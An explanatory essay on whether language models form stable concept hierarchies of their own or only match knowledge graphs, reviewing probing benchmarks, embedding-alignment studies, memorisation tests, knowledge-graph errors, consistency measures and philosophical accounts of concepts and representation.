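# Do language models hold stable concept hierarchies of their own, or only match a knowledge base?

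## What is a concept hierarchy, and what can it be compared with?

A concept hierarchy is a set of concepts ordered from specific to general. In medicine, for example, an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a kind of pediatric surgeon, a pediatric surgeon is a kind of surgeon, and a surgeon is a kind of medical specialist. Librarians, biologists and insurers build hierarchies like this, and computer scientists store them in databases so that programs can reason with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer correctly when asked whether one concept is a kind of another. Researchers disagree about whether the models do this by organising concepts in a stable way or by reproducing, one at a time, statements that people have already written.

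### Concepts and the is-a relation

The simplest definition treats a concept as a set of instances. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024), the IBM Research paper that the surgeon example comes from, defines "medical specialist" as everyone whose occupation is a medical specialty, and "surgeon" as a subset of those people. The set has to include members who do not exist yet. The textbook section *16.2 Classes and Properties* explains that if "chair" meant only the chairs now in the world, nobody could design a new one. It also notes that two concepts can have exactly the same members and still differ. For example, "green unicorn" and "chair 124 meters high" are different concepts, though both sets are empty. Philosophers usually require more of a concept than membership, but the set definition is enough to explain what follows from accepting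 a hierarchy.

The is-a relation links a subconcept to a broader concept, and each such link is called an edge, as in "A surgeon is a medical specialist". English also uses "is a" to place an individual in a set, as in "Christiaan Barnard is a surgeon". Wikidata, a large public database, has a separate property for each use. The definition of *subclass of (P279)* requires every instance of the narrower item to be an instance of the broader one, and includes a warning to editors not to confuse it with "instance of". In practice the distinction is not always clear, because a Wikidata item can be an instance of one thing and have instances of its own. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues therefore merged the two properties when they extracted their medical hierarchy.

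A concept can have more than one parent, so a hierarchy need not be a tree. An orthopedic pediatric surgeon is both an orthopedic surgeon and a pediatric surgeon, and a square is both a rectangle and a rhombus. According to the textbook, true trees are rare, and the famous example is the Linnaean classification of living things, which forms a tree because of evolution.

### Four properties, and what follows from them

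Uceda-Sosa and colleagues list four properties most people would expect of any such hierarchy. Here, A stands for the narrower concept and B for the broader one.

- Every A is a B. Every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon.
- Some B are not A. Some surgeons operate only on adults, so they are not pediatric surgeons.
- The relation is transitive: if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Pediatric surgeons are surgeons and surgeons are medical specialists, so pediatric surgeons are medical specialists.
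- Subconcepts inherit properties. If medical specialists must hold board certification, then surgeons must hold it, and so must pediatric surgeons.

The second property is easy to overlook, but without it "surgeon" and "pediatric surgeon" could be two names for one set, and the edges could form a cycle. The fourth makes a hierarchy useful, because an author can state a fact once, at the highest level where it holds, and everything below inherits it. It also needs the most care, because strict inheritance covers only what is true of every member, and many everyday generalisations ("birds fly") have exceptions.

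These properties turn a short list of statements into a longer one. The surgeon example starts with three stated edges:

1. orthopedic pediatric surgeon → pediatric surgeon
2. pediatric surgeon → surgeon
3. surgeon → medical specialist

Applying transitivity to edges 1 and 2 gives orthopedic pediatric surgeon → surgeon. Applying it to edges 2 and 3 gives pediatric surgeon → medical specialist. Combining the first of these new edges with edge 3 gives orthopedic pediatric surgeon → medical specialist, and no further edges follow. Logicians call the full set of stated and implied edges the deductive closure, which here has six edges. A chain of *n* concepts needs only *n* − 1 stated edges, and its closure has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For example, a chain of ten concepts has nine stated edges and 45 in its closure.

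If each stated edge is strict, in the sense of the second property, then the converses of all six edges in the closure are false. Not every medical specialist is a surgeon, for example, and not every surgeon is a pediatric surgeon. The rule about board certification also passes to three subconcepts. Someone who writes down three edges and one rule is therefore committed to twelve further statements: three implied edges, six statements that a converse is false, and three applications of the rule to subconcepts. A researcher can turn each of them into a question.

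A database program with the transitivity rule derives every edge in the closure, but a language model is not guaranteed to. This is why implied edges make more interesting questions than stated ones. "A surgeon is a medical specialist" probably occurs in many texts, while "an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist" may occur in very few, so the model has to get it right some other way.

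### Reference graphs

Researchers can check a model's answers against a reference graph, an external knowledge base with concepts as nodes and relations as edges. Most work on concept hierarchies uses WordNet, Wikidata or ConceptNet.

WordNet is a lexical database of English that George Miller and colleagues at Princeton began in 1985. Its basic unit is a set of synonyms that stand for one concept (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The noun "leaf" belongs to three such sets, one each for the plant organ, the sheet of paper, and the hinged flap of a table. Hyponymy, the transitive relation between a narrower concept and a broader one, orders the noun sets into a hierarchy.

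Wikidata belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Volunteers and automated programs have edited it since 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Each entry has a number that stays the same in every language ("medical specialist" is Q3332438), so two concepts don't get confused just because they share a name.

ConceptNet is more loosely organized. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 and collected facts from visitors to a website, according to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*. Luminoso Technologies later developed it as open-source software. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes. Is-a is only one of its 36 core relations, which also include "part of" and "used for". Each node is a word or phrase, often with its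 different meanings left unseparated, so a single node for "lead" covers every meaning of the word. The quality of the volunteers' edges also varies. ConceptNet's *Edge list* correctly lists leather as a kind of material, but a few lines later it lists "Hongkong" as a kind of "in china".

These graphs therefore differ in what they count as a concept as well as in their edges, and a model's answer can match one but not another. ConceptNet imports part of its content from WordNet, so matching both is weaker evidence than matching two independent graphs. Even the best-maintained graph contains debatable choices. Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, use Wikidata as their reference but decline to treat it as the definitive truth.

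### What a language model has instead of a graph

Developers train a language model to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers then train the model further to answer questions. No one enters an edge at any stage. Speer and colleagues drew much the same contrast between knowledge graphs, which hold statements that someone put there, and an older technique, word vectors, some of which are learned by predicting words from their neighbours.

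Wikidata's entry for "surgeon" lists its broader concepts, and anyone can read it. But whatever a language model has learned about surgeons is spread over a very large number of weights, and no known procedure lists it all. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper and test small, selected hierarchies instead.

Researchers with access to a model can also look for a hierarchy in its activations, the vectors of numbers that each of its layers computes for each token. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, and they depend on context, so the vector for "surgeon" in a sentence about tree surgeons will generally differ from the one in a sentence about hospitals. Researchers can record these vectors and test whether, say, those for "pediatric surgeon" and "surgeon" have a geometric relation that also holds for other pairs joined by an is-a edge.

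A model may have a concept hierarchy even though we can't read it directly as a graph, just as a person may. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and it comes from comparing the reference graph, the model's answers, and the model's activations.

Comparing a model's answers with the graph measures agreement. Comparing the answers with one another measures internal consistency, which means that they don't conflict. This second comparison doesn't use the graph to judge which answers are right, though researchers often use one to choose the questions. Comparing answers across different wordings, tasks, contexts and repeated samples measures stability, which is whether the hierarchy stays the same. Researchers can also compare the model's activations with the graph or with its answers. They might find the graph's structure in the activations, or a structure that fits the model's answers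 better than it fits the graph. But a structure in the activations might play no part in producing the answers, so this comparison can't simply replace the others.

### Agreeing, disagreeing and contradicting oneself

Agreement and internal consistency need not rise and fall together. In an invented example, three models answer the same four questions. The reference graph contains the surgeon hierarchy above, so the reference answer to each question is "yes".

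| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a surgeon a medical specialist? | yes | no | yes |
| Is every surgeon a medical specialist? | yes | no | yes |
| Is a pediatric surgeon a surgeon? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a pediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | yes | no | no |

Model A is consistent and agrees with the graph.

Model B scores poorly, matching the graph on only one question out of four, but its answers are consistent with one another. Someone who uses "medical" in contrast to "surgical", as hospitals often do when they divide their departments, would be expected to answer the same way, because they would exclude every kind of surgeon from the category. This is consistent disagreement, meaning a uniform position that contradicts the reference graph. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether it is a mistake or a different and defensible use of the word.

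Model C matches the graph on three of the four sentences, but it is the only one of the three models that contradicts itself. It accepts that every surgeon is a medical specialist and that a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, but rejects that a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. A benchmark that counted matches with the graph would rank C far above B, while a test for a coherent ordering of the model's own would rank B above C, at least on these four answers. Four answers are very little evidence. Model B might contradict itself on a fifth question, and Model A's training text might have contained all four sentences.

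The labels "consistent agreement" and "consistent disagreement" come from a 2025 paper by Uceda-Sosa and colleagues. They apply the labels to question clusters, which are groups of yes/no questions that should all receive the same answer if the reference graph is right.

### Why the difference matters in use

Companies that use language models often care more about their own knowledge graph than about a public one. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues (2024) give the example of an insurer. A general knowledge graph classifies a bicycle as a vehicle, but an ordinary vehicle policy does not cover bicycles, so the insurer wants its chatbot to treat them as non-vehicles in every conversation.

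A model's concept hierarchy matters more when the model has to apply rules written in general terms. Suppose a hospital adopts the rule that all surgeons work at most four days a week, and lets staff ask a chatbot about it. A cardiac surgeon will ask about cardiac surgeons, which the rule doesn't mention. To answer, the model has to treat cardiac surgeons as surgeons and apply the four-day limit to them.

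If the model always denies that cardiac surgeons are surgeons, the hospital will find out the first time anyone tests the case, and it can add a definition to the model's instructions or choose another model. Inconsistency is harder to detect. If the model applies the rule to cardiac surgeons under 95 percent of the wordings staff might use, an administrator who tries three independently chosen wordings has about an 86 percent chance of seeing three correct answers and approving the system. The model will then get about ten of the next two hundred questions about cardiac surgeons wrong, and the surgeons who receive those answers will have no particular reason to doubt them.

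## What does agreement with a knowledge graph show?

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model trained only on text could serve as a database of facts. They took facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, turned each into a sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence", hid the last term, and had each model rank about 21,000 words to fill the blank. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The percentage of known facts is the model's precision at one, or P@1. The strongest model they tested was BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words anywhere in a sentence.

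The larger version of BERT scored 32.3 percent on Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences scored 33.8 percent, with generous help matching names to entries. BERT's score surprised people because nobody had trained it to answer questions. But a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent.

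One of the 41 relations was Wikidata's "subclass of", and one of its examples shows how crude the scoring was. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and "dog" third. The reference answer was "dog", so this counted as a miss, even though "dogs" names the right category. The scoring could also overstate what the model knew. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might do well after learning only which words tend to occur together.

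In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of Wikidata facts with the same relations but with every answer equally common. BERT's P@1 fell from 30.4 percent on the original set to 16.5 percent on the new one, yet it produced much the same mix of answers. Often the mix hardly changed even when they hid the subject too, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In a test of class membership, BERT named the right class for 30.2 percent of instances with the wording "X is a Y" and 52.6 percent with "X is a small Y", although size has nothing to do with class membership. Cao and colleagues concluded that the second wording scored higher because it drew out words that were common answers in the test.

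*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) altered probe sentences by inserting a negation or putting a misleading word in front ("Talk? Birds can ___"). According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, negations and irrelevant additions made BERT's accuracy drop steeply.

BERT is small and old by current standards, so we can infer little about a 2026 model from BERT's particular failures, but test design still matters. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses a newer test, BEAR, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to complete sentences, each containing a different answer from a fixed list. One answer is true and the rest are plausible but wrong. This test would avoid the bulldog problem, provided the list didn't include both "dog" and "dogs". *REAP*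 (2026) treats the original question as an engineering task and presents a method for building knowledge base entries from a language model's answers alone.

Tests designed for facts in general also fit is-a edges badly, because some edges in a concept hierarchy follow from others. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) points out that these tests assume nobody can predict one fact from other facts of the same relation. That is reasonable for birthplaces, since knowing where Dante was born doesn't help predict where Mozart was born. But a model that derived "an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist" from shorter edges would have the kind of organisation we are looking for, and it would get the same credit as a model that had memorised the sentence.

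### Comparing thousands of concepts at once

The best case for treating agreement as evidence of structure comes from comparing the arrangement of concepts inside a model with their arrangement in a knowledge graph, without asking the model anything. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) makes this comparison with Wikidata. It uses graph embeddings, which assign each entry in a graph a vector, here of a few hundred numbers, so that linked entries tend to lie close together. A language model also produces a vector for each word. If "surgeon", "dentist" and "violin" have similar relative positions in both spaces, a rotation should bring one set of vectors roughly onto the other.

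Their main method, Procrustes analysis, worked as follows:

1. They chose 20,000 common English words that were also single-word Wikidata entries, and collected two vectors for each, one from the language model and one from the graph embedding.
2. They compressed the model's vectors to the same length as the graph's.
3. On 16,000 of the words, they found the rotation (reflections allowed) and rescaling that brought the two sets closest together. In symbols, they chose a scale *s* and a rotation *A* to minimise the sum of ‖*sAx* − *y*‖² over all words, where *x* is a word's vector from the model and *y* is its vector from the graph.
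4. They applied the same rotation to the 4,000 words they had held back, and checked whether each word landed near its own Wikidata vector.

A rotation preserves the relative distances between words, so it can't create a resemblance by rearranging them. Christiansen and colleagues counted a hit when a word's own Wikidata vector was among the 50 nearest of the 4,000, which would happen 1.25 percent of the time by chance. The table lists results for the largest model in each of four families, against three embeddings of Wikidata.

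| Model | BigGraph | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 27.6% | 65.1% | 47.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 20.3% | 52.9% | 44.4% |
| BERT-base | 23.9% | 50.8% | 39.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.6% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

Every figure is far above chance, and larger models within a family usually did better. The test words were not used to find the rotation, so something about the overall arrangement must have carried over to them. The test also involved no questions, so wording could not steer the answers as it had with BERT.

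Christiansen and colleagues checked the result in several ways. A different fitting method (ridge regression, which predicts each number in the graph vector separately) gave the same general trend, though some of the largest models did worse with it. They also compared the full sets of distances between words using cosine similarity and found similar trends. This measure is less informative than it looks, because distances are never negative, so even unrelated spaces score well above zero. I find the check on ambiguous words more persuasive. For ada-002 and TransE, words with one meaning scored 81.3 percent and words with four or more scored 67.5 percent. One would expect this if the vectors reflect concepts, because an ambiguous word has only one vector for several concepts.

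Agreement with a knowledge graph doesn't settle the debate about whether language models understand language, although the paper concludes that it does. A graph embedding reflects every relation in Wikidata, so "surgeon" may lie near "hospital" as well as near "medical specialist". Closeness also has no direction, so even a perfect alignment wouldn't show whether surgeons are a kind of specialist or specialists a kind of surgeon. Detecting that order in a model's activations takes different experiments. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of embedding, with ada-002 scoring 27.6 percent on one and 65.1 percent on another, though both come from Wikidata. Model size alone can't explain the scores either, since BERT-base beats Pythia-6.9B on all three embeddings with about a sixtieth of the parameters.

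Another worry is that any vectors learned from text will put words from similar passages close together. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) addresses this by comparing language models with one another. The models' arrangements of words matched one another much better when the words appeared in real sentences than when the researchers scrambled the context. They also matched one another better than they matched Word2Vec and GloVe, two older kinds of word vector. So the models share something beyond simple co-occurrence, but they learn from overlapping text and could have picked up the same mistakes from it.

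In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models read descriptions and named the concepts described, with up to 120 worked examples in the prompt. The arrangement of concepts after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Models that named over 70 percent of the concepts correctly had similar arrangements, while those below 50 percent varied more. This is good evidence that models share a common structure, though that structure depends partly on the prompt. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026), which compares embedding spaces with expert classifications, warns against treating the geometry of those spaces as a complete account of meaning.

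### What models have memorised

A model can match a graph because its training text contained the graph, or contained many sentences that state the same edges. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation by giving four models the labels of concepts and asking for the codes that databases assign to them. These codes are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from the labels. For example, in the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, the code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822.

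GPT-4 did best on every database. It gave the right code for 37.5 percent of the tested entries from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and for 12.7 percent from the Gene Ontology. The figure was 1.3 percent for Uberon, an anatomy database, and 0.7 percent for a sample of 30,000 Wikidata entries. The tested models are several generations old, and newer ones may give the right code more often.

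The models were more accurate on codes that appeared more often with their labels on the web. When Bombieri and colleagues sorted Gene Ontology entries into 50 groups by web frequency, the rank correlation between frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98. They infer that the models learned the codes mainly from web pages and articles that mention them, and less, if at all, from the databases themselves.

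GPT-4 therefore had not memorised Wikidata as a table of codes. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could still memorise a sentence like "a surgeon is a medical specialist" from ordinary prose, where it appears without any code. Bombieri and colleagues didn't test is-a edges. If the same pattern holds for those edges, agreement on the well-known ones will be the least informative.

Their last experiment measured the stability of the models' answers. They repeated each question in five languages and at eleven settings of the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They scored each concept as 1 − (*U* − 1)/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of repetitions and *U* the number of different answers. Three different answers in eleven runs would give 0.8. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with stability across temperatures and 0.85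 with stability across languages. The best-memorised codes were also the most stable, although a list of arbitrary codes involves no conceptual organisation. A stable answer about surgeons could likewise be a well-memorised sentence.

*LLM-Hype*, a 2025 workshop paper by Ji, Shen and colleagues, tested twelve models directly on is-a pairs. Accuracy was generally highest when the prompt included definitions of both concepts. The definitions may have helped by revealing the answer rather than by letting the models work it out from the meanings. A definition often names the broader concept outright (a dalmatian is "a dog that..."), and Cao and colleagues had found that added context helped BERT mainly when it gave the answer away. The samples were also small, with 40 pairs in each of the five datasets, so one changed answer moves the accuracy on a dataset by 2.5 percentage points.

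### Errors in the graph

When a model disagrees with a reference graph, the graph may be wrong. Wikidata's editors can declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports that a search in late August 2024 found 86,042 cases in which a class fell under both members of a disjoint pair, and 9,951,333 in which an individual item did. More than half of the class violations involved a single pair, "abstract entity" and "concrete object".

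These figures are sums over pairs, so one item can count several times, and they don't measure the share of edges that are wrong. Because subclass edges are transitive, one bad edge near the top of a hierarchy can put thousands of classes below it in violation. The effect on a benchmark depends on which edges it samples. Suppose 2 percent of stated edges are wrong, independently of one another. In a test of stated edges, about 2 percent of the reference answers would then be wrong. But an implied edge that rests on five stated ones would have about a 10 percent chance of depending on a bad one. The graph is therefore least reliable on the implied edges that are most useful for ruling out memorisation.

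Wikidata also confuses classes with instances. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found large numbers of entries used as both, with biology and biochemistry among the worst areas. "Gene" and "protein" are typical examples. Some entries can legitimately be both, but a question built on any entry used as both may have no clear right answer.

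One remedy is to use more than one reference. *A Multi-Source Framework for Relational Validation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the relations in a model's answers with those in several expert-curated encyclopedias. Researchers can also use models' answers to find doubtful edges in the graph.

### Missing edges

A fair test needs some questions whose correct answer is "no". Otherwise, a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. Knowledge graphs contain few explicit negative statements, so researchers usually have to derive these questions from statements missing from the graph.

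Whether a statement missing from a knowledge graph counts as false depends on how researchers read the graph. A closed-world reading treats every missing statement as false. This suits an airline's timetable, because if it lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, there isn't one. An open-world reading treats a missing statement as unknown. Wikidata and ConceptNet need this reading because their contributors have never finished adding statements. A benchmark that treats missing statements as false will sometimes penalise a model for correctly answering "yes".

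Ji and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same immediate parent and assumed that neither was a kind of the other. This assumption holds for dogs and cats. But if a graph lists "square" and "rectangle" side by side under "quadrilateral", without an edge between them, the method labels the true statement "a square is a rectangle" as false.

Pairing concepts at random gives safer negatives, since a random pair is rarely joined by an is-a edge. But it also makes the questions easy, because a model needs very little conceptual organisation to deny that a surgeon is a kind of umbrella. Negatives drawn from closely related concepts are harder and more informative, but they are also the most affected by missing edges. Explicit disjointness statements would justify a "no" even on the open-world reading, but only where editors have added them correctly.

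### A consistency measure that depends on the graph

In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that sounds as if it avoids these problems. They asked whether a model that answers a question correctly also knows the relevant background. They took the questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and the background facts from ConceptNet.

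For each CommonsenseQA question, the researchers found the ConceptNet edges that directly joined two concepts mentioned in the question or its answer options. They turned each edge into a yes/no question, such as whether books are used for school, and made a negative counterpart by replacing the second concept with a random common word that ConceptNet did not link to the first by the same relation. To reduce the effect of wording, they tried several phrasings and answer words and used the combination that the model gave the highest probability.

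The background score for a question is then

*S*_B = ½ × (share of ConceptNet edges the model accepts + share of missing edges it rejects).

The task score *S*_A is 1 if the model answers the CommonsenseQA question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Sahu and colleagues predict a correct answer whenever *S*_B is at least some threshold *t*. Conceptual consistency is the average precision of this prediction:

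CC = AP(*S*_A, *Ŝ*_A), where *Ŝ*_A = 1 if *S*_B ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Average precision summarises the results over all thresholds. In an invented example, a model answers four questions.

| Question | Background score | Answered correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | no |

At a threshold of 1.00, the only prediction is for question 1, and it is right, so precision is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 adds questions 2 and 3, and two of the three predictions are right, so precision is 2/3. The average precision over the points where a correctly answered question is added is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

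Sahu and colleagues tested models with up to 66 billion parameters and found moderate consistency that generally grew with size. The growth is hard to interpret because they measured consistency by average precision, which tends to rise with accuracy. On a large set of questions, even an uninformative background score would give an average precision about equal to the share of questions the model answers correctly. Larger models answered more questions correctly, so their consistency would have risen somewhat even if their background knowledge had not predicted which questions they answered correctly.

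A more basic problem for our question is that ConceptNet determines what counts as correct throughout. A "yes" is scored as right if ConceptNet contains the edge, and a "no" if it doesn't, which is the closed-world reading in practice. CommonsenseQA also derives its questions from ConceptNet. The measure therefore relates one kind of agreement with ConceptNet to another. A model that coherently disagreed with ConceptNet on every CommonsenseQA question would have no correct answers, so there would be no precision to average.

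The measure also does not detect contradictions. If the four surgeon questions from the earlier example served as background facts, Model C would still outscore Model B, although only Model C gives contradictory answers. Sahu and colleagues wanted to predict when a model would be right, and they distinguish their measure from tests of logical consistency. A test that gave Model B credit for its coherence would have to compare the model's answers with one another.

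## What would count as a concept of the model's own?

A model's coherent answers are evidence that it has concepts only if having a concept involves being coherent, and philosophers disagree about what having a concept involves. Language model researchers disagree too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing specialists thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

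Part of the disagreement is about the word "concept". The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats it as a theoretical term with many possible definitions. A definition that required everything involved in human conceptual thinking, including working memory and control of attention, would exclude most other systems, while one that required only a general capacity to combine ideas would include young children and perhaps some computers. Shea advises saying which attributes one means and what they explain. The table does this for five accounts of concepts, using the surgeon example.

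| A concept is... | Having a hierarchy means that... | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ability to sort and use cases | whoever the model counts as a surgeon, it also counts as a medical specialist, but not the reverse | describe people without naming their occupation, and ask the model to classify them | the model counts someone as a surgeon but not as a medical specialist |
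| a role in inference | the model draws conclusions about surgeons from statements about medical specialists | state a new rule for medical specialists, then ask about surgeons | the model accepts the edge but doesn't apply the rule |
| an internal state that carries information and that the system uses | the activations carry the order of the concepts, and the answers depend on it | read the order with a probe, alter it, and see whether the answers change to match | the answers stay the same |
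| a pattern that makes behaviour predictable | a short list of edges predicts the model's answers | fit the list to some answers and predict the rest | a simpler rule, such as "always yes", predicts just as well |
| something partly fixed by the linguistic community | the model's words have the community's meanings, and the model follows at least part of the community's ordering | trace the model's use of the words, and compare its classifications with those of experts | the words have no link to the community's use, or the model misses even basic inferences |

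None of these accounts requires the model to have invented the concept. People learn nearly all their concepts from other people, and the concepts are still theirs.

### Sorting cases

Someone who has the concept of a surgeon can usually recognise surgeons under many descriptions and treat them accordingly. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a similar account for language models, arguing that training to predict text rewards connecting different descriptions of the same thing. A model that links "the orange bridge in San Francisco" with "the Golden Gate Bridge" can use what it has learned from one description to predict text containing the other. A model would never learn a distinction that never improved its predictions. Its categories therefore need not match Wikidata's, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that some will match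 no human concept.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tests this kind of ability by having models name a concept from its description. A test of hierarchy would include two questions about each description. Given "She repairs heart valves in newborn babies", for example, the model should classify her as both a surgeon and a medical specialist.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they mean different trees by the two words. So being able to sort things correctly may not be necessary for having a concept. It may not be sufficient either. Robert Brandom, a philosopher of language, contrasts a person who calls something red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot sorts correctly, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured.

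### Roles in inference

The parrot lacks the connections between "red" and other concepts. According to conceptual role theories, these connections make a concept the concept it is. Brandom's version, inferentialism, adds that using a concept commits the speaker to what follows from it. Anyone who calls Christiaan Barnard a surgeon is committed to the claim that he is a medical specialist, and other people can hold them to it.

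In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply conceptual role theory to language models. A postage stamp, one of their examples, could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, so no physical feature seems essential to it. Its role is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such relations between concepts from text because human concepts produced the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon. They don't claim that current models have complete human concepts, and they treat reference to objects as one optional part of a concept's role.

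On this account, an is-a edge is an inference the model makes, and reciting the corresponding sentence is only weak evidence that it makes that inference. A model that had memorised "a surgeon is a medical specialist" but never applied a rule about specialists to surgeons would have the edge only to a very small degree.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) presents a thought experiment against accounts of this kind. Two communities live in such different worlds that they share no concepts, but their languages happen to have the same words with the same statistics. A model could not determine from the text which world the words were about. The argument requires only that such a coincidence be possible. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise argues that even inferentialism needs some link to the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is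 a cat". These are serious objections to roles as a complete theory of meaning, but they are weaker objections to the claim that a model has a hierarchy. If the two communities' words had the same statistics, a model could learn the same ordering from either of them, even though it would be unclear what the ordering was about.

### Can a model be wrong about its own concepts?

Suppose that a concept's role in inference completely determines its content. Model B, which denied that surgeons are medical specialists, then uses "surgeon" and "medical specialist" in different roles from ours. So it has different concepts, and its answer may be true of them. Consistent disagreement would be impossible, because any model that seemed to disagree with us would just be using different concepts.

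A difference in one inference also changes the roles of connected concepts, and then of the concepts connected to those. Two people who disagreed about anything would therefore share no concepts. If a hospital gave a chatbot a new rule about surgeons, the rule would replace the chatbot's concept of a surgeon.

The usual reply is that two roles can be similar without being identical. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of water. When people discovered that water is H₂O, they connected it to hydrogen and oxygen and even revised what they applied the word to. But they already had a concept of water, and it gradually became richer. Speakers before and after the discovery could still talk about the same thing.

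This reply makes consistent disagreement possible again and suggests how to interpret it. Suppose we ask Model B thirty more questions about surgeons, such as whether they operate on patients and whether they have medical degrees. If it gives the usual answers to 28 of them, its concept of a surgeon is close enough to ours for us to disagree about surgeons. Questions about other specialties would then help explain the disagreement. If Model B excludes every specialty that operates and accepts all the others, it probably has the narrower category that some hospitals use. If it accepts ophthalmologists and obstetricians, who also operate, it is more likely mistaken about surgeons.

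Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, two critics of these theories, objected that similarity of role presupposes the shared concepts it is supposed to explain. To count "surgeons operate on patients" as an inference we share with Model B, we have to assume that "patient" means the same for both of us. Work cited by Piantadosi and Hill offers a partial answer. Researchers aligned word vectors from two languages well enough to translate between them, using the overall arrangement of the vectors and no matching pairs. But this doesn't establish how similar two roles must be. There is also no agreed way to weight inferences, though sharing "surgeons operate" surely counts for more than sharing "surgeons wear clogs".

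### States that carry information

So far nothing has depended on what happens inside the model. Many cognitive scientists explain thinking by internal representations, and their accounts make the activations relevant. Machine learning researchers already call almost any intermediate vector a "representation", but this usage is too loose to distinguish a concept from any other step in a calculation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun:

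- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

For the information criterion, Harding uses the mutual information between the property *Z* and the activations *h*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so subtracting that cross-entropy from *H*(*Z*) gives a minimum for the information the activations carry about the property. For example, if half the words in a test name medical specialists, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe with an expected cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on new words would mean that the activations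 carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word names a medical specialist.

The model might still ignore this information. Harding's test of whether the model uses it is to change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, leave everything else in them alone, and see whether the model does worse at its task. Both parts of this intervention are difficult. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires it to become less readable to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. The same activations also carry information about many other properties, and removing information about one can damage information about another.

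The third criterion allows for misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, no model could misrepresent anything.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Anthropic researchers that comes close to meeting these criteria for a single concept. The researchers found a feature (a direction in the activations) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, and even named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Researchers still debate whether the sparse autoencoder, the method used to find this feature,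 finds features that the model itself uses.

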